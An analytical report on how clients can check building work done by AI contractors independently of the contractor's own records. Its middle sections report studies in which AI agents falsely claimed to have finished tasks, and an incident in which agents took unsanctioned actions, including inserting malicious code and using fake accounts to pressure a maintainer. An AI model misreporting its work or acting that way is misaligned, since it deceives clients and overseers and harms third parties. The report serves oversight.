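# Verifying construction work done by AI contractors without relying on their reports

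## How building work is checked, and what changes when the builder is an AI

Construction inspection means checking building work against the drawings, the specification and the law, both during the work and at the end. A client cannot judge most of a building by looking at it once it is finished, because concrete hides the steel inside it, soil hides the foundations, and plasterboard hides pipes and fire seals. Work that later work will cover is called concealed work. To know about it, a client has to look before it is covered or rely on somebody's record.

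Until recently the builder was always a person. AI systems now help to design buildings, plan schedules, drive excavators and report progress, and clients may soon sign contracts under which an AI system directs most of a job. In this report, an AI contractor is an AI system, together with the machines and people it directs, that designs or builds physical works for a client under limited human supervision. The operator is the company or person who runs the AI contractor and signs the contract. The client faces the same problem as with a human contractor, because the party that gets paid when the work is finished also writes most of the evidence that it is finished.

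### Who looks at the work, and what they can see

The contractor's crew makes the first checks, inspecting its own work as it goes, often with a checklist. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's procedure *Inspection and Test Plans* (2016) lists this as self-inspection. Larger contractors add a quality manager. *Construction Contract Quality Management Specification* (2025), which covers work for New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, requires the contractor to appoint one who acts independently of day-to-day construction. The crew and the quality manager see more than anyone else because they are on site before the concrete is poured, but they work for the company that loses time and money when a check fails.

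The client's inspector does not work for the contractor. NZTA's *Independent Construction Monitoring and Quality Assurance Services Specification* (2025) gives the job to a contract administrator who must be commercially independent and free of undue pressure to sign anything off. The administrator attends agreed stages of the work, runs random tests in addition to the planned ones, and sends samples to a laboratory other than the contractor's. US rules make a similar distinction for federally funded projects on the National Highway System. Under eCFR's *Quality Assurance Procedures for Construction*, a state may count the contractor's own test results when it decides whether to accept a road. But FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 23. Highways § 23.637.205 Policy* reserves the tests that validate the product for the state's qualified staff or its agent, and expressly excludes the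 contractor and its suppliers. The weakness of using a client's inspector is that one person visits for only a few hours, and the client has to rely on the contractor's records for the rest of the week.

The public authority mostly does not fill this gap, though many clients assume it does. East Devon District Council's *Site inspections* warns English builders and owners that the council's visits check compliance with the Building Regulations and are no substitute for full supervision by the owner's architect, surveyor or clerk of works. A building inspector interviewed in the trade magazine Construction Management described seeing "only a snapshot of the work". In *Cornwall Council (19 009 779)*, an English homeowner complained that a council inspector had missed roof defects that cost at least £25,000 to put right. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's position was that whoever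 commissions the work is responsible for making sure it reaches the required standard.

The laboratory measures what the others can only look at, such as the strength of a concrete sample, but it can't check what happened before the sample arrived. NZTA treats the client as the laboratory's customer, even where the contractor made the agreement, and has the laboratory release every result, pass or fail, to the client, the contractor and the administrator at the same time. The contractor can then no longer hide a failed test, but it could still send the laboratory a good sample in place of a bad one.

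### The data hall and its test plan

From here on, this report uses an invented project as its example. A client orders a small reinforced-concrete data hall (a building for computer servers) from an AI contractor. The hall stands on 40 bored piles (concrete columns cast in drilled holes). The work also includes 2,000 couplers (threaded sleeves that join reinforcing bars end to end), 30 separate concrete pours, and power and cooling systems.

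An inspection and test plan organises the checking in a table that lists each check, its method, its acceptance criterion, who does it and when. An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that work must meet before the client accepts it. The figures in the three rows below come from *ST-PI-C2 Cast-in-Place Concrete Piles* (2024), a specification for bridge and road structures from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport. The choice of inspector in the top row and the witness point in the bottom row are made up for the data hall.

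| Check | Method | Acceptance criterion | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and steel cage of each pile | Survey, tape measure, visual check | Pile set out to finish within 75 mm of its planned position; room for at least 75 mm of concrete over the steel | Client's inspector | Before concrete; hold point, 24 hours' notice |
| Soundness of all 40 finished piles | Integrity test along the full length | Limits in AS 2159, the Australian piling standard | Independent specialist whom the client approves | Before anyone trims the pile heads; hold point, 5 business days to review results |
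| Strength of 4 piles | Dynamic load test: a heavy blow to the pile head, with sensors recording the response | Measured capacity at or above the test load | The same specialist | After the concrete hardens; witness point |

A hold point is a stage beyond which work may not continue until a named person has checked and released it. NZTA notes that clients usually place one where the work would be impossible to inspect or hard to correct later. For example, once the concrete is poured, the steel cage inside it is hidden for the life of the building. At a witness point, the client is invited to watch, but work may continue if nobody comes.

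Only four piles get a load test because the South Australian rule sets a minimum of 10%. ARTC says in its procedure that inspecting and testing everything is in most cases "neither practical nor desirable". It advises setting the frequency according to risk, then raising it for problem work and lowering it where results stay good. It also suggests inspecting after a series of small activities and just before the major one that covers them up.

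When the work is finished, the contractor hands over the as-built record, which is the set of drawings, models and data presented as showing what it built rather than what the designer drew. For a pile, an audit checklist from Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads (2025) includes the integrity test, an accredited laboratory's strength report, the level of the pile's base, a geotechnical engineer's certificate and the record of the pour. South Australia asks for the installation records within 12 hours of finishing a pile. Some of these documents come from outsiders, but the base level and the pour record normally come from the builder, which for the data hall is an AI.

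### What AI does on building projects in late 2026

AI is already common in the office. *7 AI Agents Tailored to Construction* (Fabris, 2026) describes it as present in almost every aspect of home building. ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry* gives examples, most of them based on vendors' claims. nPlan forecasts delays with models trained on what it says are more than 750,000 past project schedules. Buildots gives clients hard-hat cameras to wear during ordinary site walks, then compares the pictures with the digital building model and the schedule. The British contractor Sir Robert McAlpine has used that system across more than 260,000 square metres of live projects, partly to check subcontractors' bills, so an AI reading of photographs already bears on who gets paid.

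Samsami's June 2026 review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, gave a more cautious assessment of systems that reason or move. It rated camera-based agents mature for safety and progress monitoring, but physical robots mature only for narrow jobs such as aerial survey. It found agents built on language models in areas from design to contract management, but rated them mature in none of these and unreliable for safety-critical calculation. The review draws on literature going back to 2014, so some of it describes systems far weaker than current ones, and the part about physical machines was out of date within two months.

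In August 2026 the San Francisco company Bedrock Robotics put excavators with empty cabs to work on active American sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a Zachry Construction project with 1.2 million cubic yards of earthworks. Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) reports that this followed a year of testing under human supervision. A site manager sets the plan, and the machines stop if a person comes too close. Oitzman's *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (2026) reports that the work so far consists of clearing, cut and fill, rough cuts and preparing the ground for foundations. It adds that a machine calls for human help when it gets stuck, and that teams of different machines working together are still being planned. During the supervised testing, a manager at the contractor Sundt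 told the trade magazine ENR that Bedrock's excavators made up about 10% of machine use on a site with about 700,000 cubic yards to move.

Small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success so far, but that is starting to change (Thibault, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, 2026). Caterpillar is also working with the startup FieldAI on autonomous equipment (Thibault, *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*, 2026), and the contractor MasTec plans to use a system from Gritt across its solar sites (Thibault, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, 2026). Robots are becoming less specialised too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes general AI models that plan a physical task, call on a robot's separate skills and check the outcome. In an early evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat purpose-trained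 robot controllers on many benchmarks without task-specific training.

A limited search of news up to early December 2026 found no case of an AI agent running a building project from start to finish, but it did find agents hiring people for small-scale building work. The startup Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna a credit card, internet access and up to $100,000 to create and stock a store. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which collects several outlets' reports, Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards, and hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. Luna had first tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because of trouble with a drop-down menu. In another experiment, described in *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, an office agent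 named Bengt hired a man to assemble a gym, instructed him by phone, watched through a camera and paid him.

Painting and shelving are much simpler than laying foundations, and even this project involved people. Andon's founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Fortune (2026) reported that the shop's two permanent workers are formally Andon's employees, so their legal employer is a company run by people. Andon told the trade outlet Blooloop that Luna needed people because general-purpose robots were not yet good enough. A data hall ordered today would need many more workers than the shop did, to fix steel, pull cable and commission the cooling plant. The example therefore goes somewhat beyond documented practice, though each part of it has a precedent.

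### What differs from a human builder

The checks described above grew up around human builders, and some of their strength comes from facts about people that no specification mentions.

Different people make different mistakes. If three crews tie the steel for the data hall's piles and one misreads the drawing, two thirds of the cages are still right. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, so a model that misreads the required concrete cover as 50 mm may repeat the error in all 40 piles. An error in every pile is easier to catch, because it shows up in the first pile anyone measures. But if another copy of the same model does the measuring, it may well misread the drawing the same way and miss the error.

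Working hours also change. Bedrock told Equipment World's *Autonomous Construction Equipment Startup Bedrock Robotics Lands $80M in Funding* that its kit allows machines to run 24 hours a day, although in August 2026 the company was still only planning night work. South Australia's pile rules require the contractor to give one hour's notice when a hole is ready for inspection, and to pour within 24 hours of finishing the hole or scrape at least 25 mm off its walls and base. A drilling rig that finishes at 2 a.m. could therefore call an inspector for 3 a.m. under the rules. With several rigs running, the client must either pay for night inspectors or let the machines wait, and the longer they wait, the more pressure there is to approve the next hole without a proper inspection.

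Inspectors have long taken a complete and consistent file of records as a modest sign of honest work. ARTC, for instance, expects a completed and verified checklist to give a customer confidence that the worker knows the important steps. The same file is much weaker evidence when it comes from an AI contractor, because an AI can forge it with little effort. Queensland's checklist for a concrete pour covers the delivery docket, the batch and arrival times, the concrete's temperature, the weather and the slump, a quick measure of how stiff the wet mix is. A person forging 30 such records would have to invent hundreds of entries that agreed with each other, and would probably make a mistake, but a language model can produce the whole set in minutes at almost no cost.

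Driverless machines also leave fewer people on site who could object to bad work. On an ordinary site, a steel fixer who notices missing bars may tell the inspector or complain to someone who will. Workers whom an AI agent hires by phone for one task may never meet each other or see the drawings, so they may not know that anything is wrong.

An engineer who signs a false certificate can lose their licence and, in serious cases, go to prison. An AI agent can't be punished in either way, but its operator can lose money and reputation, so the contract has to impose the penalties on the operator.

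Some of the differences can make cheating easier to detect. Bedrock's equipment includes eight cameras, lidar (laser scanning) and GPS, so an autonomous excavator can produce a much fuller record of a day's work than a human driver could remember. But unless the contract provides otherwise, the operator or its supplier will hold that record, so it won't be independent evidence.

### Three causes of a false record

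Suppose the data hall's records show 2,000 tight couplers when only 1,960 are tight. The completion report is false, and it could have become false in three ways.

One cause of false reports is honest error. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a robot whose grasping skill reports success while its wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The robot made the commanded movement but missed the cup. A machine that turns a coupler the right number of times on a badly cut thread would make the same kind of mistake, and the agent directing it would pass the result on in good faith.

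Careless reporting is different because nobody has looked at the work being reported. Luna told NBC News by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the shop, which sells no tea. Luna then wrote that it tended to make up plausible details under conversational pressure, and its first emailed reply also listed signing the lease as one of its jobs. Andon Labs found the text system more reliable than the voice system, but both made things up. The equivalent on a building site is marking a coupler "checked" without inspecting it, because the form has a box for it.

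Deliberate deceit means that the agent or its operator knows about the 40 loose couplers and files a clean record anyway, perhaps to release a payment. Researchers have started to measure how often AI agents report falsely and how much of that looks deliberate.

The client sees the same paperwork in all three cases. NBC's reporters called some of Luna's statements lies, Luna blamed conversational pressure, and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way. A client who has to diagnose the cause before choosing a check will choose late and often wrongly. It is safer to choose checks that would still work if the contractor knew about the defect and wanted to hide it. A second program that compares the coupler log with the drawings may catch a slip in the log, but it will pass a carefully invented one. An inspector who picks 50 couplers without warning and tests them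 with a wrench gets readings that do not depend on what the agent believed or intended.

Checking work independently of the contractor's reports costs the client money and can seem to treat every contractor as a suspect. It is less insulting than it looks, because human builders have long worked under such arrangements. NZTA tells its contractors and administrators to work collaboratively with the client, and in the same pair of documents requires the administrator's samples to go to a separate laboratory. Once someone finds a false record, its cause does matter, because a worn thread-cutter and a forged log call for different remedies.

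## How far an AI agent's report of finished work can be believed

A false completion claim is a report that work is finished or correct when it is not, whether through error or deceit. To measure how often AI agents make such claims, researchers need separate records of what the agent claimed and what an independent scorer found for every task. Several groups published such data in 2026, but none of it comes from a building site. The closest comes from robot arms moving small objects on a table.

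### Robot arms in simulation

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on 30 tasks, such as standing dominoes in a row, screwing in a bulb until it lit and seating a graphics card in its slot. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent tried every task with each of 13 sets of robot commands, which ranged from raw joint angles to ready-made skills such as picking and placing. An attempt ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate program then used the objects' logged positions to determine whether the attempt had succeeded, and the agent never saw the verdict.

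The analysis of claims covers one layout of each task, or 390 simulated attempts per agent. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

The agents usually had evidence that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the instructions and the last camera images each agent had received, but not the agent's own account. On 23 of the tasks, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it accepted at least 95% of the true ones. In one attempt, Codex reported that it had built a chain of dominoes, mentioned that one had fallen, and still declared the task complete. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code, 92.1% for Codex).

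The 23 tasks leave out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as whether the robot had played a tune correctly or found the beaker of acid. On those the fresh copy rejected many attempts that had in fact succeeded. Much of a building resembles those six tasks, since a photograph of a finished slab looks the same whether or not the couplers inside it are tight. (A later section covers how well AI systems judge site images.)

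Bai and colleagues also ran 650 attempts at five of the tasks with a real robot arm, and a human operator judged the outcomes. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of its attempts and Codex in 56.9%, compared with 80.0% and 75.4% on the same tasks in simulation. The researchers give no claim rates for the real arm, so the claim rates of 82.1% and 70.9% apply only to simulation.

### What the word "done" is worth

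A client who hears "done" needs to know how likely it is that the work is bad. In simulation, Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of attempts, and 26.0% of those claims were false, so about 25% of all attempts (0.946 × 0.260 = 0.246) were failures that it called complete. Those made up 82.1% of its failures, which puts its overall failure rate at about 30% (0.246 ÷ 0.821). Hearing "done" should therefore have lowered a client's estimate of the chance of failure from about 30% to 26%.

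The same calculation for Codex gives 0.918 × 0.218 = 0.200, and 0.200 ÷ 0.709 = 0.282. A report of "done" therefore lowered the chance of failure from about 28% to 22%.

An agent's claim to have finished changed the odds of success so little because the agents made that claim in almost every attempt. The percentages are consistent with 369 claims in 390 attempts for Claude Code and 358 for Codex. If those counts are right, every attempt without a claim failed. An admission of failure was therefore always correct in this data, and a client could have acted on it immediately.

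Suppose again that 40 of the data hall's 2,000 couplers are loose, and that the AI contractor reports loose couplers as tight at Claude Code's rate of 82.1%. It would report about 33 of the 40 as tight, along with the 1,960 good ones, so the client would learn about only about seven of the loose couplers. Among the couplers reported as tight, 1.7% would be loose, compared with 2% of all couplers. The rate for real couplers could be very different, but the calculation would be the same.

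*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a more extreme example from software, in which one model handed in work in every trial but solved only 44% of them. Because the model always handed something in, its users could not infer from a submission whether the work was right. Under Jarmak's rule, a worker's own report can move a job no further than "outcome ready", and only independently observed evidence can complete it. On a building site, a report of "done" would then be a request for inspection, which is still useful because the inspector knows when to come.

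### A benchmark with fewer false claims

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates of false claims of success. Agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each, and a hidden program scored the results. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success in three of those. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failures when it ran in the researchers' own control software, and in 11 of 41 in Claude Code. The table applies the calculation above to both benchmarks.

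| Benchmark and agent | Chance of failure before any report | Share of failures that the agent called a success | Chance of failure after a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench, Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 30% | 82% | 26% |
| RUIBench, Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 28% | 71% | 22% |
| CodeActionBench, Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| CodeActionBench, Opus 5, researchers' software | 51% | 34% | 27% |
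| CodeActionBench, Opus 5, Claude Code | 55% | 27% | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra ran through Codex in both benchmarks, but it reported 71% of its failures as successes in one and 15% in the other. The 15% is based on only 20 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, which is still far below 71%.

Differences in how agents end an attempt may explain part of the gap. CodeActionBench has a single closing command with a true-or-false field for success, which agents are instructed to use both when they have finished and when they cannot go on. RUIBench has separate commands for declaring completion and giving up. An agent that has to choose between "true" and "false" may be more likely to consider whether it succeeded.

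Time limits explain some of Opus 5's lower rates but little of GPT-6 Astra's. Lyu and colleagues cut off any attempt that used up its budget, and many of Opus 5's failures ended that way, without a claim. When Opus 5 failed and did give a verdict, it reported success about 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 out of 17 such cases, or 18%. The two benchmarks also used different tasks and robot commands, and neither team tested a change to the closing question alone, so its effect is unknown.

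Clients should ask an AI contractor to answer "met", "not met" or "not checked" for each criterion, since this takes almost no effort, but they should not expect too much from the answers. Opus 5's claims in CodeActionBench were more informative than Claude Code's in RUIBench, but Opus 5 also failed more often, and about one in four of its success claims was false.

### Why checking each step did not fix the final report

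Bai and colleagues tested automatic checks like those an operator might say its machines run after every action. They added a check after each grasp and each placement, and these checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. They then ran 60 attempts without the checks, 60 in which the agent received the check results, and 60 in which the system also retried failed actions.

Without checks, 14 of 16 failed attempts (87.5%) ended in a false claim of completion. With reported results, 13 of 16 did (81.2%), and with retries, 15 of 20 (75.0%). The falling percentages overstate the improvement, because the number of false claims hardly changed. Retries succeeded for only 2 of 32 failed grasps.

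A task can fail even when every action in it succeeds. A robot can set each domino upright and still leave a gap too wide for the falling chain to cross, and checking each placement will not reveal the gap. In the data hall, every coupler in a pile's steel cage could reach the right torque while the whole cage sat 100 mm too low, so somebody has to measure the cage's level as well as the couplers' torque.

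Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, found a similar limit with older models in simulated houses. After each action, they told agents whether the target was too far away or the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on every measure with this feedback. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of episodes without it and still in more than half with it. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports with the feedback, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and the share of tasks it both finished and reported correctly rose by less than one percentage point. Feedback on individual actions mostly helped the agents whose reports already matched what had happened.

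An agent that does the work better makes fewer false claims, but its remaining failures can be harder to spot. When Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write short programs instead of ordering one movement at a time, its failures fell from 38 to 22 in 90 attempts, but the share of those failures it reported as complete rose from 71.1% to 86.4%.

### Reports on software and office work

Most AI agents work on computers, where researchers can compare a report with a full log of what the agent did. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions. One researcher checked each report against the log, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

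A report can describe finished work and still get a detail wrong, so this figure is not a failure rate. Yang and colleagues sorted a different set of 339 claims by type of error, all of which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations and 8.3% misattributed evidence, with some claims counted more than once. The set contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it may underrepresent the ones that are hardest to see.

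Many of the false reports accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy after checking the old version. In construction, the second mistake would be like a contractor filing a genuine laboratory certificate for pour 12 as proof of the strength of pour 13. The certificate would pass any check for forgery, so an inspector would have to match the sample to the pour to catch the mistake.

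Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. A client could use such a tool to check an AI contractor's paperwork, but it depends on a trustworthy log. A coding agent's log records the commands that ran and the computer's output, but when a building contractor's log lists a coupler as "tight", that shows only that someone or something entered the word.

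*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the actual database. In simulated airline and retail work, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checks may help, but Advani does not treat it as proof that checking caused the lower rate, because only one of the three settings allowed it and that setting produced just 15 false claims. In a second benchmark of personal-app tasks, run with models from 2024 and earlier, the rate was 75.8% among failures where the agent had stated an outcome.

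Advani also asked five language models to judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. None did much better than chance, and confident closing language swayed them. Those models are now old, and the detector built by Yang and colleagues, which used a newer model and a list of things to look for, did far better. Still, a client who asks an AI system to read a completion report and say whether it sounds right is using the weakest method tested in these studies.

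### Error and deceit

The rates above do not show why the agents made false claims. Chen and colleagues checked how far each task had progressed when an agent falsely reported success. Across ten models, the agent had made no progress in 65% to 88% of these cases. Even these reports were not necessarily lies. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and that behaviour alone can't show which. Codex's domino report is also poor evidence of concealment, since it mentioned the fallen domino.

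Extra steps that an agent takes to make someone believe something false are better evidence of deceit, because an error such as misreading a camera image would not explain them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw conduct of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Out-Law News reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and no known real-world harm. AISI said it was treating the matter as "a serious security incident". Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

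Such conduct seems to be much rarer than ordinary false claims. After four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. It found no further cases as severe, although one of Anthropic's models was checking the work of others. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. These findings don't give a rate for construction, but they suggest that a client will receive far more mistaken or careless reports than deliberate lies, and that an agent that does lie may also make up supporting evidence.

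Deliberate deception is harder to tell from error with an AI than with a person. If a human foreman records a torque reading for a coupler that nobody installed, he almost certainly meant to deceive. A language model can invent a reading without any plan to deceive, much as the shopkeeping agent Luna invented an order of tea. Stronger signs of deception would be an agent editing old records after an inspector asks about them, or working more carefully when it has reason to think someone is watching.

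### Whether the figures apply to building sites

An operator could fairly object that these tests used dominoes and software rather than construction work. Benchmark designers choose tasks that agents often fail, whereas a contractor would give its machines repetitive work that they mostly get right. The robots in these tests also relied on general-purpose models and a few cameras. A machine built to tighten couplers would measure torque directly, and its operator would have tuned it over thousands of repetitions. The 30% failure rate in RUIBench is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the data hall's couplers will be loose.

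Building sites give an agent less feedback than RUIBench, which sent the agent new images after every turn in which it moved an arm, or than programming, where an agent can rerun a test in seconds. On site, concrete soon covers the steel, and strength results arrive weeks after the pour. But the RUIBench agents made most of their false claims with the evidence of failure already in their images, so a shortage of feedback was not their main problem. The clearer effect of having less feedback on site is that a false claim survives longer. The programmers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged claim, whereas a client who finds a loose coupler after the pour has to break concrete.

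The calculation applies to construction even though the percentages do not, and a client has no good reason to assume a better result until somebody measures one. A client, an insurer or a group of operators could take that measurement on a real project. The AI contractor would first file its claims with a time stamp, so that nobody could change them later. The client would then pick items at random and, before later work covered them, send an inspector who had not seen the claims to measure each one. The sample would have to include items the contractor had reported as faulty or unfinished, because without them nobody can work out how far to believe its claims.

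When defects are rare, it takes a long time to measure how often the agent reports them. If the inspector tested 200 couplers from the data hall and found four loose, the estimated defect rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%, but four loose couplers would be too few to show how often the agent reports a loose one. A quicker way would be to build a practice cage away from the works, deliberately loosen 50 of its couplers, and have the agent inspect and report on it as if it were part of the job. The contract would need to allow such tests, and the agent should not know which cage is the practice one, because it might then report on that cage more carefully than on the real ones.

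Any measured rate would also go out of date when the operator changed the model. On the same customer-service tasks, Advani found that the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. An operator that updates its software halfway through the piling could change how reliable its reports are, so the contract should require it to tell the client before any update.

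## Fixing the design and the acceptance criteria before work starts

Even if every pile and coupler in the data hall matches the drawings, the building could still be too weak because the drawings are wrong. If an independent engineer drew the structure, an inspector who compares the steel with the drawings is checking the contractor's work against someone else's design. When an AI contractor both designs and builds the hall, the same inspection shows only that the contractor followed its own design.

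Suppose the client needs a data hall with a floor of 1,000 square metres that can carry 10 kilonewtons (kN, here the weight of about a tonne) of servers per square metre. The structure weighs 24,000 kN and the plant on the roof 2,000 kN, so the 40 piles must carry 36,000 kN, an average of 900 kN each. The agent misreads the brief and allows for only 5 kN per square metre, which gives 31,000 kN, or 775 kN per pile. Its arithmetic is correct, and inspectors confirm that the position and steel of every pile match the design. The load test on four piles also succeeds, because the test load came from the same calculation. The safety margin may keep the hall standing, but the client has lost part of that margin without knowing it.

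### The Aneha case

In November 2005 the Japanese public learned that Hidetsugu Aneha, a licensed architect near Tokyo, had deliberately forged structural calculations for condominiums and hotels while working as a subcontractor to other architects. An advisory council to the land ministry counted 99 buildings with forged calculations among the 205 he had worked on (社会資本整備審議会, *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について*, 2006). He entered earthquake loads that were too small and concrete strengths that were too high, altered results, and replaced pages of the printed inputs and outputs. The resulting designs specified steel bars that were too thin and too few (Los Angeles Times, *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*).

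Japanese engineers divide the sideways force a building can resist by the force the code requires. A building fails the code if the result is below 1. The result was below 0.5 for 33 of Aneha's buildings, and officials feared that such buildings would collapse in an earthquake of "upper 5" on a scale that goes up to 7.

Six private inspection agencies had approved 57 of the forged designs, and 29 public authorities had approved the other 42. The ministry's emergency investigation committee, 構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 (2006), found that reviewers had come to treat the output of ministry-approved software as lawful in itself. They rarely examined the model behind it, and many knew less about structures than the designers did. The calculations for a ten-storey building could run to 300 pages, and The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005) reports an official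 at one agency saying that checking everything was impossible. The private agencies also competed on price and speed for customers who could choose their own reviewer.

Site inspections did not catch the problem either. According to the committee, people on some sites had doubts about the drawings, but nobody raised them, partly because builders thought it was enough to build what was drawn. Some buyers had paid their own architect to check the structure, but that architect also missed the forgery, since hardly anyone at the time imagined that calculations might be forged.

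Outside information led the inspection agency eHomes to audit its own approvals on 20 October 2005, according to a timeline in a Korean engineering journal (정, 2005, *일본 구조계산서 위조 사건의 충격*). Aneha confirmed the forgery five days later. An eHomes official called the falsification skilful, while Aneha said an ordinary check would have stopped it. Both had blame to avoid, but the whistleblower, the designer Tomoyuki Watanabe, agreed with Aneha. He told parliament that the false figures were noticeable at first glance and that he had first noticed them 18 months earlier, according to The Japan Times' *Aneha fraud easy to see* (2005). An engineer who studied the figures could apparently detect the forgery, although 35 reviewing bodies had missed it.

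Aneha went to prison for five years for falsifying data on six buildings and for perjury (The Japan Times Weekly, *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed*, 2008). A June 2006 law raised the penalties for designers, required inspection during construction for apartment blocks of three or more storeys, and added a second structural review for larger buildings. In that review, an examiner reruns the calculation in approved software from the designer's electronic input data.

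Rerunning the calculation with the same inputs exposes altered results and swapped pages, but it won't catch a false load unless the examiner questions the inputs. It can miss honest mistakes in the same way. *Compliance with building standards*, from the government research institute NILIM, describes checks on two samples of buildings by designers other than Aneha, one of 103 buildings and one of 389. About 1% were not earthquake resistant, but about 24% of the first sample and 13% of the second contained calculation errors. Most of the errors came from models that did not match the real building. The samples favoured difficult designs, so ordinary buildings may do better, but a client is clearly more likely to encounter a modelling error than deliberate falsification like Aneha's.

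### Recalculating from the loads

A checker should therefore start from the loads the building has to carry. In the data hall, an independent engineer would take the 10 kN per square metre from the client's brief, work out the wind and earthquake loads from the code and the site, and build a separate model of the structure. Only then would the engineer compare the result with the agent's. A rough calculation like the one above would reveal the missing 5,000 kN in minutes, and the full model would show whether any single pile carried far more than the average.

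The checker should not take the loads from the contractor's file. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) recounts how Chubu Electric, a Japanese power company, fabricated the simulated ground motions it submitted for the safety review of its Hamaoka nuclear plant. The fabrication became known in January 2026. Even a perfect recalculation that started from those motions would have given a wrong answer.

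Britain has used more independent checks for higher risks since several bridges failed during construction in the early 1970s. The table follows a version of National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) that the agency has since replaced.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m, fully standard design | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
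| 1 | Single span of 5 m to under 20 m, fully standard design | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same company |
| 3 | Span over 50 m, novel design, difficult foundations, or critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect | A separate company that the approving authority accepts |

The data hall is a building, so these rules would not apply to it, but a client could borrow them. Category 3 is the sensible choice, even though the hall's spans alone might put it in category 1 or 2. Its piles and couplers are critical and hidden, and using an AI designer is itself new.

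National Highways forbids the designer and the checker to exchange calculation sheets, and requires the checker to build separate models and take responsibility for the software used. The two may still talk to make sure their results are comparable. This is a reasonable response to the valid objection that structural design involves judgement, so an outsider who ignores the designer's intentions may reject sound work. JSCA, Japan's association of structural engineers, complained in *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008), a year after the new law took effect, that some reviewers were making excessive demands and causing designers needless work.

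Honest engineers can also reach different answers. The committee reported that some Japanese buildings failed under one calculation method and passed under another. The client, the operator and the checker should agree on the method before anyone knows the result, so that recalculation can settle a dispute. The Japan Times Weekly (2006) described a case in Fukuoka in which the former head of a design firm admitted using false data but called his calculations legitimate. The city had three buildings recalculated, and two came out 10% and 15% below the minimum.

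Because copies of one AI model share the same faults, even a checker from a separate company should work out the loads by hand or with a different model from the one that designed the hall. (The next section deals with who is independent enough to act.)

### Freezing the design and controlling changes

The client's brief is the first document to fix. The committee recommended that clients give designers a written record of the performance they need and the limits of the site and budget. For the data hall, this would include the floor load, the heat the servers give off, the design life and the power supply. The client or an adviser should write the brief, because if the agent drafts it, the checker will again start from the agent's assumptions.

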